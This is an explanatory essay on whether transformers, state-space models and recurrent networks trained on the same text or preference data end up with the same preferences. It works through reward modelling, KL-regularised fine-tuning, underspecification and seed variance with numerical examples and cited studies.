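# Do different neural architectures trained on the same data end up with the same preferences?

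## What the question means and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters until its predictions fit the training data. Engineers can train networks with different designs, or architectures, on the same text or on the same record of which answers people preferred. Whether the resulting models favour the same answers, tasks and values depends on how much of a model's character comes from its data and how much from its architecture. Developers steer preferences largely through data, so it matters whether a dataset that works well on one architecture will have the same effect on another.

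*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes any deep learning system by four components: the architecture, the data, the task (a measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule, which includes the parameters' random starting values. A clean test of architecture would change only the network and keep everything else the same, which few studies of preferences do.

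### From raw text to a preferred answer

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the order in which it applies them. Most current language models are transformers, which relate each word directly to earlier words through an operation called attention. State-space models, such as Mamba, instead keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it as they process more. Recurrent networks, an older type, also pass a summary from word to word. All of these models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words produced by a separate program called a tokenizer.

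One example can illustrate the remaining terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes it from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on the answers of many models. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies only with the name of Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because officeholders change. The person preferred the second answer.

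In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. If a document contains the words "the president of South Africa is", training raises the probability of the name that follows, which would be Zuma in an article from 2015 and Ramaphosa in one from 2020. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

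That further training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, such as a well-written reply about Ramaphosa. Preference data are pairs of answers to one question, each pair marked with the answer someone preferred: here, Ramaphosa over Zuma. A reward model is a model that learns from such pairs to give any answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap in scores into a probability:

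P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

If the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score would fit the same judgements equally well. To test whether two reward models agree, a researcher therefore has to compare their rankings rather than their raw scores.

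Preference optimisation then shifts the language model toward preferred answers. PPO raises the expected score from a reward model, with a penalty for moving far from the model's starting point. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Here, "base model" means whatever model a round of fine-tuning starts from, whether it has only been pretrained or has already been trained to follow instructions. PPO's penalty makes the base model part of the objective, so two base models with identical reward models can produce different final models even if the optimisation works perfectly.

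The Ramaphosa answer is both more up to date and longer than the Zuma answer, so a network that learned "prefer current facts" and one that learned "prefer long answers" would both choose it. The two networks would choose differently if the correct answer were short and the outdated one long. A learner's tendency to pick one pattern over another when the data fit both is its inductive bias. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs of the same architecture on the same dataset still differ if their seeds differ.

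### Three things that could converge

Two networks could come to resemble each other in their representations (the patterns of internal activity they produce for an input), in their predictions of the next token, or in their preferences. Networks that are similar in one of these ways can fairly easily differ in another.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) analyses networks that turn the context into one vector and hold another vector for each candidate token. A token's probability depends on how well its vector lines up with the context's. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the output unchanged, so predictions can at best determine the representation up to a change of coordinates. If two such networks make identical predictions and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map connects their representations.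 Real networks only ever make nearly identical predictions, and the guarantee does not hold in that case.

For example, one network might place four candidate words at the points of a compass, with each context's vector close to the word that should follow it. A second network swaps the north and east words, along with their contexts. The north and south words are opposite each other in the first network but not in the second, so no linear map can turn one layout into the other. If all the word vectors are then lengthened, both networks put more probability on the right word, until their predictions are almost identical while their layouts remain as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist however small the average gap in predictions. They also found image classifiers that perform similarly well but have markedly different representations, so the problem isn't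 limited to constructed examples.

Models with similar predictions can also make different choices. Suppose one model, asked to pick task A or task B, gives A a probability of 51%, and another gives it 49%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is less than 0.001. But if each model outputs its likelier option, they make opposite choices every time. Questions that reveal preferences make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so two models can match closely on average and still differ on those questions.

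Two networks can also share a representation and still prefer different answers. A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in its representation. Suppose two networks represent each answer by the same two features, how current it is and how brief it is, so that the Ramaphosa answer is (1, 0) and the Zuma answer is (0, 1). If the first network's weights are 2 and 1 and the second's are 1 and 2, the first scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher and the second scores the Zuma answer one point higher. The same distinction between representation and weighting applies to values. A value representation is internal activity that encodes a concept such as care, fairness or harm, while value weighting is how much that value counts for a model when it conflicts with another.

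### What counts as a preference

Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether having a preference requires a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a mentalist view on which humans, and perhaps higher animals, have preferences as states of mind, while machines only behave in ways an observer can interpret as choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop the mental part. Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), rejects both positions and treats preferences as dispositions, which quite different inner workings can produce. This suits a comparison of architectures, so "preference" here means a stable disposition to choose or rank one option above another, with no claim about feelings.

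Guala also gives an example of two people making the same choice with different preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Pizza Vesuvio is closed, while Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. Models can also make different choices despite having the same preferences. On the South African question, a model that picks the Zuma answer may prefer short answers, or it may have learned from old text that Zuma is president. Models trained on different data learn different facts, and this difference in knowledge can be mistaken for a difference in preference.

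Researchers also distinguish stated preferences, the principles a model endorses when asked in general terms, from revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, make this distinction and measure revealed preferences with detailed scenarios, such as a trolley heading for five people. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these scenarios are still hypothetical, so the model's answer has no consequences for it. In their own experiments, a model chooses between two tasks and then carries out the one it chose. This seems the better test, though the only consequence for the model is having to do the task. The team also shuffles the order of the options because several models strongly favour one position whatever option is there, which is a stable habit but hardly a preference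 that researchers want to compare across architectures.

A model's measured preferences can depend heavily on which answers the question allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models twice, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in dilemmas, and compared the two rankings. When models had to pick a side both times, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", it rose to about 0.7, because the weak comparisons dropped out. When the dilemmas allowed those answers as well, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below. Llama models still mostly picked a side in the dilemmas, while some Mistral models declined to in nearly all of them. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a ranking where a model has hardly any preference, and two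 architectures may then appear to disagree when their choices are nearly random.

### Why a difference between Llama and Qwen is not yet an effect of architecture

Most studies of preferences compare model families, meaning models from one developer that share a recipe, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. All three families are transformers, and Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who compares model designs, is struck by how little the basic structure has changed from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 4. The families still differ in some architectural details. Raschka notes that Gemma 3 and Qwen3 use different activation functions (the simple non-linear steps inside each layer), and that most layers in Gemma 3 27B use only nearby text, while one in six uses the whole sequence.

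The other differences look larger. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a tokenizer with 151,669 entries, compared with 262,000 in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens of text and images. Gemma 3 also learned by distillation, imitating the probabilities that a teacher model gave to possible next tokens. Each developer then fine-tuned its model in its own way. Outsiders can't correct for the differences in data because developers do not disclose their pretraining mixtures. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) points this out, and had to base its own calculations on six guessed scenarios.

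*The Randomness Floor* (2026) measured how non-random models' next-token probabilities are. Three transformer families scored nearly the same, averaging 0.338, despite their different data and vocabularies, while Mamba2-2.7B, a state-space model, averaged 0.670. Architecture may well explain the gap, but this Mamba model is also smaller than the main transformers in the study and was trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. The agreement among the transformers is in some ways more informative, since it held across several differences at once.

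Studies fall into three broad designs, and they differ in what a disagreement between models can establish.

| Design | Held fixed | Still differs | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, different architecture | Pretraining text; in the better studies also tokenizer and amount of training | Architecture; often size and training settings, slightly | An effect of architecture, if it exceeds the spread between seeds |
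| Same preference data, different base model | Preference data; usually the fine-tuning method | Architecture, pretraining data, tokenizer, earlier fine-tuning | An effect of the base model as a whole |
| Deployed models | The test questions | Nearly everything, including the preference data | A difference between products, cause unknown |

The first design, a matched-corpus comparison, offers the most control. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), for example, uses the Parc models: a transformer, a state-space model and a recurrent network, all trained on the same web text. But pretraining is expensive, so such models tend to be small, and a small model with no fine-tuning has little that could be called a preference. The second design trains reward models on different base models, such as Llama and Gemma, with the same human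 judgements. This gets much closer to preferences but does not control the pretraining. The best-controlled evidence is therefore the least direct, and no single study avoids this problem.

### Chance as the yardstick

Training runs differ even when only the random seed changes, so a difference between architectures is hard to interpret without knowing how much runs vary by seed alone. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of one transformer on one corpus, differing only in their starting parameters and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. Three failed, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Someone who had trained only one of the failed runs could easily have blamed the architecture. The paper's later comparisons count two models as equal if their ranges overlap. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language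 Models* (2026) similarly separates models that differ only by seed from those with small changes of recipe and those with larger changes in data, training or architecture.

A hypothetical experiment shows how to separate the effects of architecture, preference data and random seed. Researchers pretrain a transformer and a state-space model on the same text, then fine-tune each separately on preference datasets A and B. They use three seeds for each combination, which makes twelve models. Each model then makes 100 choices between a frank answer and a flattering one, and its score is the number of times it picks the frank one.

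| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 67, 70, 73 (mean 70) | 47, 50, 53 (mean 50) |
| State-space model | 63, 66, 69 (mean 66) | 39, 42, 45 (mean 42) |

The overall mean is 57. Models trained on dataset A average 68 and those trained on dataset B average 46, a gap of 22 points. Transformers average 60 and state-space models 54, a gap of 6. Changing from B to A raises the transformer average by 20 points and the state-space average by 24, so the effect of the data depends slightly on the network, which statisticians call an interaction. To compare these effects on one scale, we can square each model's distance from 57 and add up the squares, which gives 1,644. The data account for 1,452 of this total (88%), the network for 108 (7%), the interaction for 12 (1%) and the seeds for 72 (4%).

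The network's share is only 7 per cent, but differences between seeds alone would rarely produce one that large. The seeds' share comes from eight independent differences (two in each of the four cells), or 9 each. The network's single difference contributes 108, twelve times as much. The interaction contributes 12, about what chance would give. In this example, then, the preference depends mostly on the data and a little on the architecture, and there is no good evidence that the data affect the two networks differently. With one seed per cell, a researcher might have drawn 67 for the transformer on dataset A and 69 for the state-space model, and reported the architectural effect in the wrong direction.

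The percentages depend on which datasets are compared. If A and B had been two random halves of one dataset, the data's share would have been almost zero and the network's share would have been larger, even with the same networks. Averages can also hide disagreement, because two models that each pick the frank answer on 70 of 100 questions could still differ on as many as 60 of them. It is safer to compare the models' answers question by question.

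In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds. They then compared the models' patterns across 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to answer differently when only the wording of a question changes. Models with the same base had more similar bias patterns than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

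## Theory: when the same data should and should not fix the same preferences

In theory, unlike in that experiment, two networks can train on exactly the same text and have enough of it. Architecture should then make no difference, at least to what the networks predict. The argument for this is short, but its conditions are the more important part.

### The argument from cross-entropy

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q over the training text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a corpus contains many passages in which someone shows a friend a poem. In 75% of them the friend flatters the poet, and in 25% the friend is frank. If a model gives flattery a probability of q, its average loss on these passages is

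−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

This comes to 0.56 when q is 75%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 1.11 when it is 25%. No value does better than 75%, which is simply the frequency in the corpus. The same holds for every context, because the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = Σ P(context) × [entropy of the text's next token + KL(text ‖ model)]

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler term is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the text's. So a transformer, a state-space model and a recurrent network that reach the minimum will all assign flattery a probability of 75%. In this limit, the corpus alone determines how much a pretrained model leans toward flattery.

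The argument assumes that each architecture can represent the text's probabilities and that training finds the minimum, but neither is guaranteed. For instance, a state-space model's fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, so its best prediction may be worse than a transformer's. The condition that matters most for preferences is that a context must occur in the text. The sum weights each context by its probability, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing, whatever the model does there.

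Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a toy language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They trained a transformer on these strings and then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training. The model still completed such prompts with matching counts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. Two more transformers, one with extra training on helpful examples and the other on corrupted ones, reached the same test loss but matched the counts at very different rates. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias. Architecture could contribute to that bias, but an experiment with only transformers can't show that it does.

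Training constrains a model almost as little in rare contexts as in impossible ones. If the poem passages make up one context in a billion, putting flattery at 25% instead of 75% raises a model's average loss by about half a billionth, too little for any evaluation to detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a model built to have this ability and construct another that lacks it, though its predictions are arbitrarily close to the first model's. Most preference questions arise in rare contexts, so two architectures could finish pretraining with practically the same loss even if one puts flattery at 75% and the other at 25%.

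This is only a possibility. A network uses the same parameters for every context, so what it learns from millions of ordinary conversations also affects what it predicts about poems. If two architectures generalise from common contexts to rare ones in the same way, they will agree on the rare ones too. Whether they do depends partly on how similarly they represent the text.

### Why representations might converge

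*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are approaching one shared statistical model of reality, and it gives three reasons. First, every task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks. (Predicting the next token in all kinds of text amounts to a great many tasks.) Second, if a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, and so more likely to converge on it. Third, although large networks could fit the data in endless complicated ways, deep networks tend toward simple fits, and the paper suggests that this simplicity bias grows with size.

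The argument from many tasks seems the strongest of these for comparing architectures, since it depends mainly on the data. The argument from simplicity also assumes that the same solutions are simple for both networks. But copying a name from 5,000 words back is easy for a transformer, which can look at the name directly, whereas a state-space model must have kept the name in its summary since reading it.

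Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared representation could be. They describe a representation by its kernel, a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, where similarity is the inner product of the two inputs' vectors. Consider a learner that receives pairs of words and has to tell pairs that occurred near each other in a text from random pairs. Its best score for a pair is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

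PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If "kind" and "gentle" each make up 1% of the words in a text, they would make up 0.01% of nearby pairs by chance. If they actually make up 0.04%, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. When a learner scores pairs by inner products, its kernel at the optimum equals the PMI plus a constant. The PMI depends only on the text, so all architectures that reach the optimum have the same kernel, and their vectors differ only by rotation and reflection.

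To extend this from text to images, Huh and colleagues assume that each kind of observation captures everything about the underlying event, which they admit is unrealistic. A comparison of architectures on the same text doesn't need that assumption. *Reality and Practice* points out that the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic of the data, so the mathematics supports convergence on patterns of use without any claim about a Platonic reality behind them.

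The derivation covers only learners that compare pairs, whereas most language models predict the next token, and the similarities that Huh and colleagues measured between real networks were far from complete. Even identical representations would not determine how each network weights what it represents. A kernel can place "frank" close to "honest" and "tactful" close to "kind" without showing whether honesty or kindness counts for more.

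Models with nearly identical predictions can still have dissimilar representations, as Nielsen and colleagues noted. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) identifies conditions under which similar predictions do come with similar representations. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives an action and produces an output at each step. One example in the paper alternates between printing 0 and 1 while the action is "continue" and freezes while it is "stay". This requires only two hidden states. A four-state machine can behave identically, but its states form two pairs of equivalent states, and merging each pair gives the two-state machine.

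Cifuentes proves that this smallest machine is stable for two restricted classes of transducer, meaning that if two systems behave almost alike, their smallest machines are almost alike too. In the first class, the hidden state is a vector that each step transforms linearly. In the second, the last state, action and output together determine the next state. The result fails without such restrictions. The theorem therefore supports convergence if trained networks contain something like the smallest machine of a suitable class. There is some experimental evidence that they do for the second class but, according to Cifuentes, none yet for the first.

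### The same outputs from different insides

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal representations. They study a network simple enough to analyse, with two layers and no non-linear steps. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x, and the second turns that into an output W₂W₁x. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so for any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to QW₁x and leaves every output unchanged.

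As a hypothetical example, the two reward models below both score an answer as 0.5 × length + 0.5 × kindness, with each feature in suitable units.

| | Hidden activity | Output weights | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-heavy network | 2 × length, 1 × kindness | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 × length + 0.5 × kindness |
| Kindness-heavy network | 1 × length, 2 × kindness | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 × length + 0.5 × kindness |

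No test of the scores could distinguish these networks, but they represent the answers differently inside. In the length-heavy network, a difference in length puts two answers twice as far apart as an equal difference in kindness does, and the reverse is true in the other network.

Braun and colleagues then show that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its parameters forces it to adopt a representation that reflects its task. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. An error in an output weight does more damage when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and an error in the first layer does more damage when the output weights are large. The most robust network therefore has small hidden activity and small output weights, and the paper shows that the training data then determine how similarly it represents any two inputs. If length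 and kindness are uncorrelated with unit variance, the most robust network for the score above would represent only their sum, so making an answer one unit longer and one unit less kind would leave the network's hidden activity unchanged.

But different definitions of "small" can lead to different representations. Minimising the hidden activity and the output weights gives a unique set of similarities, and so does minimising the weights of both layers, but the two sets generally differ, even for networks that compute the same function. Two architectures with different pressures toward small weights could therefore have different representations, even if each one's representation is reproducible.

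The proof covers only linear networks. To check non-linear ones, Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity until the responses to 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its classifications of the training images did not change. Ordinary training would never produce this pattern. Simon and colleagues cite a proof by Ziyin and Chuang that stochastic gradient descent, the usual learning rule, itself makes representations converge in deep linear networks. The two results are compatible because Braun and colleagues describe every solution that exists, while Ziyin and Chuang's proof concerns the ones that training selects. So if networks do converge on one representation, the cause is at least partly how people train them and not the task alone.

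### What preference data leave open

Preference datasets are tiny beside pretraining corpora, and the features of good answers tend to occur together. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit longer and one unit kinder than the rejected one. A reward model with weight w₁ on length and w₂ on kindness then gives the preferred answer a lead of

w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 1 = w₁ + w₂

The data bear only on the sum. Weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5.

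The preferences a learner ends up with depend on how it represents the features. Suppose a learner receives length multiplied by 2 and kindness multiplied by 1, as in the length-heavy network, and trains an output weight for each, u₁ and u₂, starting from zero. The lead of the preferred answer is then 2u₁ + u₂. Gradient descent changes each output weight in proportion to its effect on the lead, so u₁ is always twice u₂. If u₂ is t, then u₁ is 2t and the lead is 2 × 2t + t = 5t. If training stops when the lead reaches 1 (a predicted preference of 73% under the Bradley–Terry model), t is 0.2 and the output weights are 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying by the scales again gives the weights on the original features, which are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for length and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for kindness.

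A learner with the scales reversed ends with weights of 0.2 for length and 0.8 for kindness. The 4:1 ratio does not depend on when training stops. Because the data contain no contradictory judgements, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and they do so in proportion to each other.

| Comparison | Length-heavy learner | Kindness-heavy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Long and kind against short and unkind (as in training) | lead of 1.0 | lead of 1.0 |
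| Long and unkind against short and kind | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, chooses the long answer | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, chooses the kind answer |

The learners agree on all the training data and on any amount of further data of the same kind. On the new comparison, one gives the long, unkind answer a 65% chance of being preferred, and the other gives it 35%.

The starting weights also affect the final ones. Suppose the length-heavy learner had begun with output weights of 0.1 and −0.2. These contribute nothing to the lead (2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0), so training doesn't remove them, and the final weights on the original features are 1.0 and 0.0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Even two base models that no behavioural test could tell apart can acquire opposite preferences from the same data. The two networks in the previous table gave identical scores to every answer, but training their output weights on the new pairs until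 the lead grows from 1 to 2 leaves the length-heavy network with 1.3 and 0.7 and the kindness-heavy network with 0.7 and 1.3.

The remedy in this example is to add a few pairs in which a long, unkind answer competes with a short, kind one, which gives a second equation. If people favour the kind answer by 0.6, then w₂ − w₁ = 0.6. Since w₁ + w₂ = 1 as well, both learners must end at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8 if they fit the data fully.

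Real networks have no explicit scales of 2 and 1, but a similar property affects what they learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call it availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. They built datasets in which two correlated features each predicted the right label 90% of the time, and amplified one of them. Networks relied on the amplified feature, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was the less reliable of the two. On the same data, deeper networks showed more of this bias than shallow ones, and non-linear networks more than linear ones, averaged over ten runs. Architecture therefore affected what the networks learned from identical data, though the task was classification and not preference.

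Hermann and colleagues' linear models came close to the statistically best use of both features. Unlike the data in the worked example, theirs contained the second equation, because the features sometimes conflicted. Their non-linear networks were still biased, so a few conflicting examples may not be enough for a language model.

In actual preference data, longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), and reward models pick up on length independently of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested a different pair of features, truthfulness and instruction-following, using a large collection of scored answers called UltraFeedback. They created preference labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then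 varied how strongly the two features correlated in training, while keeping the type of reward model the same. With a correlation of 0.6, the models were right on 67.8% of new pairs like those in training and on 59.7% of pairs in which the correlation was negative. With 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the 0.6 case is close to what developers use.

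Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define a training procedure as underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They compare such a procedure to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which the length-and-kindness example literally is. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that changing arbitrary details such as the random seed did not change ordinary test scores but did change performance on tests designed to probe particular behaviours.

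Statisticians have a parallel literature on model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, a term that goes back to Leo Breiman in 2001. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a measure called ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two equally accurate models give different predictions. For the two learners above, ambiguity is zero on pairs like those in training and 100% on pairs that set length against kindness. The practical worry is usually fairness. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate model would accept.

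When the data fit several sets of preferences equally well, the random seed, like the architecture, can affect which set a model learns. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the same network, T5, on the same corpus at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy on the same judgements. At any given size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful replies. Reward models from the same copy agreed more often. An effect of architecture on preferences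 would have to be larger than these differences between seeds.

### Why preference optimisation keeps the starting point

Underspecification disappears if the reward is complete and both models share it. Even then, two different base models keep different preferences, because of the penalty for moving away from the base model. In full, the usual objective is

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

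Here π is the model's distribution over answers, and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state the solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward r:

π_r(answer) = π_base(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. π_r is the best possible model because the objective can be rewritten as (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π_r)]. Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_r.

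Now compare two answers to the same question. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × (difference in reward)

The last term is the same for any two models with the same reward and the same β, so training shifts both models' log-odds by the same amount and the gap between them does not change.

In the poem example, the flattering pretrained base has odds of 3:1 for flattery over frankness, and the frank one has odds of 1:3. A reward that favours frankness by a factor of 2 (β times the difference in reward equals log 2) halves the odds of flattery in both models, and a factor of 10 divides them by 10.

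| | Flattering base: odds of flattery | Frank base: odds of flattery | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3:1 (75%) | 1:3 (25%) | 9 |
| Reward favours frankness by 2 | 3:2 (60%) | 1:6 (14%) | 9 |
| Reward favours frankness by 10 | 3:10 (23%) | 1:30 (3%) | 9 |

After the weaker reward, the models still favour opposite answers. After the stronger one, both usually give the frank answer, so a test that recorded only each model's likelier choice would show full agreement. Their odds of flattering still differ by a factor of nine, however, and over many answers the model from the flattering base flatters about seven times as often as the other. Another reward that favours flattery by a factor of 5 would return those odds to 3:2 and 1:6, and the models would again favour opposite answers.

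Christian and colleagues rearrange the formula to treat the difference between any two models as an implicit reward. With β equal to 1, a reward of log 9, or about 2.2, for flattery would turn the frank base model into the flattering one. A developer could cancel this difference with a reward of the opposite sign, but would have to tailor it to the base model.

The result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs stop short of it, and two models may stop at different distances, so the gap can be larger or smaller than the formula implies. The result also assumes that the models share the same β. As β grows, the penalty fades, and in the limit every model gives only the highest-scoring answer, with the base model only breaking ties. Finally, the models must share the same reward, which they often don't, because developers build reward models from language models too. Christian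 and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour different values even after the same training on the same preference data. When each model learns from a reward model of its own family, the gap between the reward models may add to the gap between the base models.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such anchor, because its objective is cross-entropy on the example answers and does not include the base model's probabilities. If 80% of the examples are frank, the optimum is 80% frank for both bases, and the original ninefold gap vanishes. Like the earlier cross-entropy argument, this applies only to contexts that the examples cover. Fine-tuning sets are small and training on them is brief, so on most questions the model stays roughly where pretraining put it. This may be why the base model mattered more than the instruction data in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment.

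## Same text, different architecture: outputs and internal representations

In theory, architectures trained on the same text should mostly agree in common contexts but could disagree in rare ones. The Parc models allow an unusually well-controlled test of agreement in common contexts, because their makers trained them all on the same text in the same order.

### Predictions on ordinary text

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compares a Pythia transformer with 160 million parameters, a Mamba state-space model with 130 million and an RWKV recurrent network with 169 million. The researchers trained each architecture with six seeds, using the same tokenizer for all of them. For each seed, the three architectures received the same sequences of web text at the same training steps. The researchers then recorded the probability that each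 of the 18 models assigned to about 78,000 words in sentences that did not occur in the training data.

From step 80 onward, the models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, whether the models differed in architecture or only in seed. In all the architectures, predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, and later those of longer sequences.

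Three simple quantities account for much of this behaviour: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Together they explained up to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence. The share then fell sharply but stayed above half.

The high correlation is therefore less surprising than it looks, since two models that had learned only how common each word is would correlate almost perfectly. It also leaves room for large disagreements. Suppose log-probabilities vary across words with a standard deviation of 3. If two models correlate at 0.93, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

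3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.93)) ≈ 1.1

A gap of 1.1 in log-probability means that one probability is three times the other, as when one model gives flattery a probability of 75% and another gives it 25%. Because 0.93 is the minimum across both seeds and architectures, we can't tell from it whether a new architecture changes the predictions more than a new seed does.

The models trained for only 4,000 steps, on about 2 billion tokens, whereas Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion. The test words came from ordinary sentences, and the researchers excluded any sentence that a classifier rated more than 10% likely to be toxic. None of the items involved a choice between values. So the models agree on everyday vocabulary, where theory already predicted they would.

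Larger models might agree more closely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between models that differed only in their seed. The models' predictions converged early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. Words that express a judgment, such as "lovely" or "clumsy", are content words, so even two seeds of one architecture are less likely to agree on them.

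### Larger models trained on the same text

Pythia, Mamba and RWKV also exist as published suites that include much larger models, all trained on the Pile, an English corpus of 300 billion tokens. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared word probabilities from models in each suite, with up to about 3 billion parameters, to the N400, a brain signal that varies with how expected a word is to the reader. On all six N400 datasets, the best-fitting model was a Mamba or RWKV model, and on one of them Mamba fitted better than Pythia at every size. So architectures trained on the same corpus seem to differ fairly consistently in their outputs. But the study had only one model of each architecture at each size, so it can't compare this difference with the variation between seeds.

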